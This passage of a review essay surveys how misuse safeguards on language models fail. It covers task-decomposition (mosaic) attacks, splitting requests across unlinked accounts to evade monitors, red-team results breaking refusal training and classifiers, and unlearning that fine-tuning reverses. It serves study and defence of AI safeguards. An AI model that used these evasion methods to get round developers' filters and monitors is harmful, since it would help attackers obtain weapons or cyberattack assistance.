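A developer can also avoid the assumptions of the main theorem because it owns the weights, so its filter can read the model's internal activity or be as large as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself have to be trustworthy, in which case one might use it in place of the model. This objection is serious if the developer distrusts its own model. If the threat is a malicious user, the developer can run a second copy of the model as the filter, at perhaps twice the cost, although a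 prompt that works on one copy may also work on the other.

### Harmless parts of a harmful task

These results all concern a harmful prompt or answer that a better filter might catch. An attacker who can divide a task into harmless parts doesn't need to send a harmful prompt or receive a harmful answer.

Suppose a newspaper runs a treasure hunt with a prize in one of a city's 64 parks. It prints six clues, including that the park has a lake and that it opened before 1900. An AI assistant has instructions not to solve the hunt, so it refuses when a player asks where the prize is. But it will tell anyone which parks have lakes, or which opened before 1900. If each clue rules out half of the remaining parks, a player can find the prize by asking six ordinary questions, one for each clue, and comparing the lists, even though the assistant never states the solution.

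In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues called this kind of attack a mosaic prompt and noted that it works only for someone who knows how the pieces fit together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can combine their capabilities to reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves the same result in a few lines. If the only rule is that p₁ and p₂ together produce q, an agent with only one of them cannot reach q, but an agent with both can. This proof rules out any general guarantee that a system is safe because each part passed its own test, but it does not show how many dangerous tasks can be divided this way.

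Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of permitted answers gives away. If someone gave the correct answer a probability p before the exchange and p′ after it, the leakage is

p′ log(p′/p)

The player's first list raises the probability of the right park from 1/64 to 1/32 and leaks about 0.03 bits, while all six lists together leak 6 bits. A filter that judged the first list alone would have almost no reason to block it. But a player who had already narrowed the search to two parks would gain a full bit from the same kind of list, and the filter has no information about which player is asking.

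Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer below ε, for every starting belief that the developer thinks an attacker might hold. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers then leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Ignoring that term, a developer who wanted to keep the total leakage from six answers below 0.1 bits would have to keep each answer below 1/60 of a bit. Their proposed safeguard randomly withholds answers. If an answer could leak one bit in the worst case, the safeguard could answer only about one request in 60, and it would refuse harmless requests as often as dangerous ones. To ensure that dangerous information "cannot be accessed at all", the developer would have to set the limit to zero, and the safeguard would then never answer.

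Any safeguard that meets such a bound also provably limits how much an honest user can learn. The limit depends on how far the user's question is from the dangerous one and on how much permitted information the answer contains. It therefore mainly affects people with legitimate questions in the same field, such as vaccine researchers.

In one set of experiments, small models tried to extract hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge from a larger model behind a safety filter. When Mistral-7B was the attacker, splitting the biology questions into smaller ones produced an average leakage score of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. Splitting also set off the filter about a third as often. On chemistry, the difference for that attacker was not statistically significant. The questions were multiple-choice, so the attacker only had to recognise the right answer, which is much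 easier than planning and carrying out a project.

An attacker can also divide the work between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many malicious tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A leading model will do the hard part, and a weaker model with poor refusals will do the easy part. When the researchers asked for programs containing a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded on at most about 3% of the tasks alone. Together they succeeded on 43%, with Claude writing a secure program and Llama adding the flaw.

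The gain varied between pairs of models. Mistral 7B already managed 24% alone and reached 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the results, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method depends on the hardest step in a task being harmless, because the leading model can still refuse a step that is recognisably dangerous.

### Monitoring requests across accounts

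A developer could respond by looking at requests together. A monitor that saw one player ask for all six lists could refuse the last. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who spreads the requests over accounts that the developer cannot connect. The paper gives the monitor every other advantage, including unlimited computing power, the full history of requests and perfect knowledge of which part of a harmful task each answer would provide.

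Suppose six accounts each ask for one list, and the company's records are the same whether the accounts belong to six strangers or to one player. Any monitor that relies on those records must treat the two cases alike, so it can stop the player only by sometimes refusing the strangers.

Sun and colleagues find that when an attacker fixes the plan in advance and tries only once, the outcome depends on which accounts honest customers use. If honest customers request the same parts from long-standing, recognisable accounts, the company can be strict with new accounts while refusing few honest customers. If they also use new accounts, any added protection means refusing more of them. When attackers can retry and see which requests get through, their chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, for any fixed low rate of refusing honest users. This holds even if honest customers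 use long-standing accounts.

The 91 tasks in Sun and colleagues' test set need about four parts each. If a company may refuse only 1% of honest requests for those parts and cannot tell an attacker's requests from the rest, the attacker has a 0.99⁴, or 96%, chance of getting all four on the first attempt. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies with that 1% limit and a 0.5% limit on refusing unrelated requests. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many honest users. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen before, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always succeeded within two attempts.

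Sun and colleagues chose tasks that divide into individually acceptable requests, so these rates do not describe harmful tasks in general. Their attacker also has a supply of unconnected accounts, which a company can make expensive or unavailable. They list three ways to avoid the result: reliable links between identities, a cost for opening new accounts, and control over how people use the answers. None of these depends on reading the requests better.

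### What the theorems leave possible

Some positive guarantees exist. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system in which users choose from approved inputs and receive only approved outputs. The developer could in principle check every combination in advance, although there might be too many for this to be practical. Such a model would amount to a large lookup table and lose most of its usefulness.

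*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines several models and decides whether to release an answer based on the probabilities they assign to it, so its guarantee does not depend on recognising harm. An answer that only one model is likely to give is less likely to be released than one that several would give. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method to exclude models that seem unsafe for a particular task, and notes that the combined risk has a provable upper bound. A bound on risk is still weaker than prevention, and agreement between models gives little protection if they all have the same dangerous knowledge and the same prompt elicits it from each.

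None of the negative theorems rules out a model that never had the dangerous capability. If the model cannot produce the harmful answer, a filter has nothing to catch, and there is no bad source for a prompt to bring out. But decomposition makes it harder to decide what the model would have to lack. In the treasure hunt, removing the prize's location from the assistant's training data would not have stopped the player, who needed only the lists of parks. The developer would have to remove the lists as well, and then the assistant could no longer help anyone else choose a park.

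## Tests of refusals and classifiers under expert attack

The theorems show that certain attacks must exist, but not how long a capable person would need to find one. Developers and outside testers measure this by having experts attack the safeguards of working models. In the best-defended areas, finding a bypass used to take minutes and now takes hours or days. But several systems that had no failures in one kind of test have failed another.

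### From request to answer

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful, harmless and borderline requests, pairs each with the response it wants, and adjusts the model's weights until it gives such responses more often. The training data might pair a question about how vaccines work with an explanation, and a request to make a virus spread more easily with a refusal. In a variant called deliberative alignment, the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The model retains its knowledge of the forbidden subject after this training but is less likely to share it.

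OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, includes a test of refusals alone. On difficult biology prompts in the most severe category, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded acceptably 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (95.8%). Some of the prompts came from red-teamers, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But an attacker also chooses difficult prompts, and would not need many attempts if one in 18 succeeded.

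Developers therefore surround the model with classifiers. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a request goes through these stages:

1. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.
2. If it does, a language model that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything high-risk.
3. While Sol writes its answer, activation classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In higher-risk uses, if these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.
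4. Other automated systems look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. OpenAI may then review the account, restrict it or ban it.

OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. Judging by its own figures, such overlap can limit how much a second check adds. On a set of difficult biology examples, the classifiers caught 87.7% from the prompt, 89.7% from the answer and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, they caught 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%.

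The overall figure presumably counts an example as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 1.3% of the biology examples and 5.1% of the cybersecurity examples. They both missed 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as many. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. It is unsurprising that the checks miss many of the same examples, because the same kind of classifier appears to do both.

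### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The longest published series of expert attacks on classifiers comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. They based the training data on a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers translated and paraphrased these and added known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, they could edit the list and generate new training data.

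After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, but they may receive the beginning of an answer that the system later blocks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier-protected system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, a participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as the answer of a model without safeguards. The participants together spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers. One report seemed to succeed at first, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let the system send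 up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An attacker could have exploited this error even though the classifier worked.

The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's own traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The paper's best-known results therefore come from two different systems, since the 3,000 hours of human attack tested the early version and the modest increases in refusals and compute were measured on the later one.

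A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that red-teamers had broken a system with the same two-classifier design. In 695,000 queries, they found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The system was vulnerable because its classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could succeed by making each look harmless on its own.

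Attacks that disguise text can also confuse the model. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Poor answers limit what an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards, but this protection seems to be disappearing. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on Sol with blocking switched off. Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

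Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the system's separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together. This was more robust but used 50% more computing power. To reduce that, they built a two-stage cascade in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier refers suspicious cases to the larger one instead of refusing them.

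In the third step, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized model, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not cause a whole answer to be judged harmful. The system sends the traffic that the probe flags, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier and combines the two scores in nearly equal proportions.

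Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, apparently because their outputs on jailbreak attempts are less alike. This at least partly remedies the problem of overlapping failures.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Share of user traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
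| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with the probe and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. To measure the refusal rate, Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That is far below the 2025 figure of 0.38%, although the rate for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design was already down to 0.073%.

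The new design clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. If the old design had faced 198,000 queries and failed at its usual rate, there is about a 12% chance that testers would have found at most one vulnerability. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes partway through the series of tests, and the classifiers guarded different models.

According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a more direct reason for caution about the final system, because its clean record comes from the same kind of bounty.

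### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Anthropic and OpenAI test their own products against their own criteria, which makes their results hard to compare. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran one set of attacks against models from four companies. Their toolkit contains 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They tried 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer.

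The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose. Subject experts reviewed these. The other half made the harmful aim obvious. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on the full 72. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

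| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The team found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced attacker hardly needed to search for them, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Neither kind of attack produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, although a bypass had been reported in June 2026. The attacks also produced none on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from their respective companies.

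The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. For the two models at the bottom of the table, the figure is a statistical lower bound. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists.

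Vulnerability to jailbreaks can vary as much within a single company as between companies. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the other four domains were about as vulnerable as before or more so. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks cost an estimated $24.

The automatic grading makes the counts conservative. When the researchers compared it with human judgements of 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change how the models compare, which is fair when one model has 448 universal jailbreaks and another has none. But the errors weaken a count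 of zero as evidence that no attack in the sample was universal. The graders also checked only whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct.

FAR.AI published the results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. By design, a model that fails the standard lacks protections that competitors already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found, and recommends independent filters on requests and answers along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations. The developers of the most robust systems it tested had worked on such layers for more than a year. In 2025, FAR.AI had written in its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical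 Research* that there were "still no technical solutions" to many of the problems its researchers found. Both statements can be true, because the Minimal Standard covers only familiar attacks.

It also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they would have been too expensive to run across so many requests, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The adaptive attacks they left for later include an automated method, announced by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

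Ordinary persistence can make an attack more likely to succeed. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, compared how often attacks on 15 models succeeded with a single message and over several turns of conversation. The rate rose from 2.19% with a single message to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It fell for a few other models, but a low rate on single messages is still weak evidence that a model will resist a determined user. Some of FAR.AI's attacks included further messages, but the researchers wrote these in advance rather than adapting them to the model's replies.

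### The AI Security Institute's red team

AISI has tested leading developers' safeguards for several years, usually with their cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The systems included Anthropic's classifiers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described finding attacks on these classifiers and helping Anthropic fix them.

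The same report contains the best-known measurement of progress. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older system using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort for an attack that worked similarly well. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

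Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found that progress was uneven. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the same model was often much easier to break in other areas. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences. A stronger model can be easier to attack, for instance if it can process a language that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. This is a practical example of the gap between filter and model in Ball and colleagues' theorem.

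A newer model may therefore be less secure than an older one. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), another vendor's ranking, gave Claude Opus 5 a security score of 94.68 in August 2026, below Claude Fable 5 (98.01) and the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (97.40). These differences fit AISI's finding, but they are small and the index does not count universal jailbreaks.

The 2026 cybersecurity tests show no comparable growth in the time an expert needs to develop a jailbreak. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

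OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each of several rounds of testing before GPT-5.6's release, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, and did not appear to make the model less capable.

OpenAI had prepared these safeguards more thoroughly than any earlier ones. It had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of the CyberGym tasks, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards until it succeeded on none. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. Despite this work, AISI found new universal jailbreaks.

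GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. This does not strictly contradict AISI's results, because FAR.AI tested Sol in the week after its release, when OpenAI had already worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported. But AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so the fixes probably do not explain the whole difference.

The other likely explanation is that AISI's experts could adapt, and knew much more about the system. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the safety reasoner's reasoning. They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, so they could adjust the next one. In an earlier test of biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, and switched off certain safeguards and enforcement measures so that the team could examine individual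 parts.

An outsider has none of these advantages and may lose an account after a few suspicious requests, so a real attacker would almost certainly need more hours than AISI did. But an attacker may have months, and an insider or a thief could obtain some of the same information. AISI's results are good evidence that universal jailbreaks exist, but weaker evidence of how quickly a criminal would find one.

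OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. For cyberattacks, it argues that serious misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would face rapidly rising costs and worse results, and might draw attention to their account long before finishing the attack.

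The argument is convincing for jailbreaks that work only once, but a universal jailbreak that lasts through a long task removes most of that difficulty. An attacker would still have to find a new jailbreak after OpenAI patched the last one, and would risk losing the account in the meantime. Those obstacles may well be enough to stop novices, which would count in a bounded-risk safety case but not towards level 3 of Google DeepMind's 2024 framework.

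## Experiments on removing a capability from the model

Refusals and classifiers leave the dangerous capability in the model, where a new jailbreak or a theft of the weights could expose it. Removing the capability is therefore the most direct way to try to meet Google DeepMind's 2024 standard.

A developer can try to remove a capability by unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. The alternative is data filtering, or leaving the dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning takes far less compute because the developer doesn't have to train the model again from the beginning, but a little extra training usually restores most of the knowledge. Filtered models have resisted such training much better, though researchers have tested them only at small scale and mostly on biology and medicine.

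### How unlearning works

The developer collects a forget set, made up of text about whatever the model should lose, and a retain set of text about what it should keep. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts each next word. A simple unlearning method called gradient difference instead minimises

−L(forget) + α L(retain)

where L is the loss on each set and α controls how much importance the developer gives to the retain set. Because of the minus sign, the model becomes worse at predicting the forget set while it stays good at predicting the rest.

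Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations in certain layers towards a random direction for text in the forget set, which disrupts how the model processes that text. For text in the retain set, RMU keeps the activations close to their original values.

After successful unlearning, the model does badly on questions about the forget set. Its weights may no longer contain the answers, or they may still contain them in a form that ordinary questions do not bring out. In the second case, further training might restore the answers.

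### Testing whether knowledge is gone or hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave this distinction a precise definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, the training data would have been different, and so would the weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights would have been the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In symbols,

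I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and tried to make a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. Since the retraining could not have taught the model those answers, any it recovered must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

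Researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They retrained the unlearned models on 628 facts and then questioned them on 157 others. One set of facts came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose questions cover knowledge related to dangerous subjects without being dangerous themselves. On facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not prevent this recovery. In one experiment with RMU, it reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to retain to 25%, and retraining still recovered the forgotten facts.

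The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy, and guessing among four options would recover at least 25%. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be relatively superficial and therefore easier to erase. A developer who tests an unlearning method on newly taught facts could easily overestimate how well it would work on knowledge from the original training.

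The test can prove that information is still present, but not that it is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

Recovery often takes much less than this. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rephrasing the question, or putting five example questions in the prompt, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that training on ten unrelated examples restored most hazardous capabilities in a model that had undergone RMU. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning can work by shifting the model's focus away from key words in a question. A prompt that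 emphasises those words can bring some of the knowledge back, which an outsider could do without the weights.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds an internal representation of the text, and a decoder, which turns that representation into words. Changing the decoder can remove almost all the forbidden information from the answers, but it can't remove the information from the internal representation, because the amount there has a lower limit that depends only on the backbone.

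### Tamper-resistant training and distillation

Some methods try to make unlearning survive further training. Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning attacks during development and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the model's answers. RepNoise adds noise to the activations that harmful text produces.

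These methods can slow an attacker down, but by how much depends on the attacker's training settings. Deeb and Roger recovered the hidden facts from a RepNoise model by trying many training lengths and learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights). *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known unlearning methods in a similar way on WMDP's biology material, and none prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates.

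*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) likewise found that neither its own method nor earlier ones withstood fine-tuning attacks of only 200 steps. But the unlearning update can be reapplied with little compute after someone fine-tunes the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could therefore reapply the update before putting the model back into use. This would help prevent customers from restoring the capability through fine-tuning, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights from doing so.

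An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, which they called the oracle, on the English text alone. The oracle represents the result of perfectly unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

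Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had completely forgotten Korean. A red team that only asked questions would have had almost no way to tell it from the oracle. Testing a model's answers, even with perfect tests, is therefore not enough to give a developer high confidence that a capability is absent.

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and it seems to transfer the first model's behavior but not the capabilities that its behavior doesn't reveal. The researchers therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a new one. The new model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned one, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never seen the forbidden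 material.

Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the damaged weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β is the size of the noise, and α determines how much of the old model to replace. A higher α makes relearning slower but the repair more costly. In tests on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60–80% of the computing power, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

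The method was less successful on Gemma 2 2B, a working language model from Google. It slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer with the original data might well do better, but this would cost nearly as much as training the model again.

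### Filtering out whole documents

If a developer is going to pay for most of a training run anyway, it can instead filter the data beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They tried to filter out the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's biology questions.

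Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. If the document contains fewer than two of the terms, it stays in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as too likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

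The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The researchers compared two versions of the filter. In the main training phase, both removed every document that the blocklist flagged (8.4% of the total). In the final phase, which uses more specialised material, the strong version again removed every flagged document (9.4%). The weak version kept flagged documents that the classifier labelled harmless, and removed about 5%.

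O'Brien and colleagues corrected the benchmark because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. On a version where the model rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, these models did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

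The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text much as RMU does.

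This was a much harder test than anyone had published for models of this size, but it was still a small attack. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the text used to train the models. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

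Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still answer biology questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found this with an open-book test of 1,000 questions they had written. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

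### Filtering out individual tokens

A blocklist removes a whole article because of a few sentences, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in an article about something else. Language models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through its English training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered out individual tokens and kept the rest of each document.

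The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove it while preserving the closely related subject of biology. To find medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that they would remove all of "insert the catheter", for example, and not just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the full training set.

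Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal gives a cleaner result but leaves gaps in the text.

The models trained for the experiments had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest one trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The models filtered by token scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects.

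Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of still larger ones. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because the unfiltered models used for comparison spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computing power, and the researchers must have extrapolated the trend well below the smallest of them. The figure is also based on how well a model predicts medical text rather than how well it could treat a patient.

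To test relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Compared with a model that had undergone RMU, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text, the one with loss masking three times as much, and the one with document filtering only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a far larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies filtered different subjects with different strictness and measured recovery differently, so we can't assume that filtering is always "ten times more robust."

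### Imperfect labels in enormous datasets

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and every classifier makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their labels on about 11% of tokens. When they added more errors at random, filtering became much less effective, with the first few added errors reducing its effectiveness the most.

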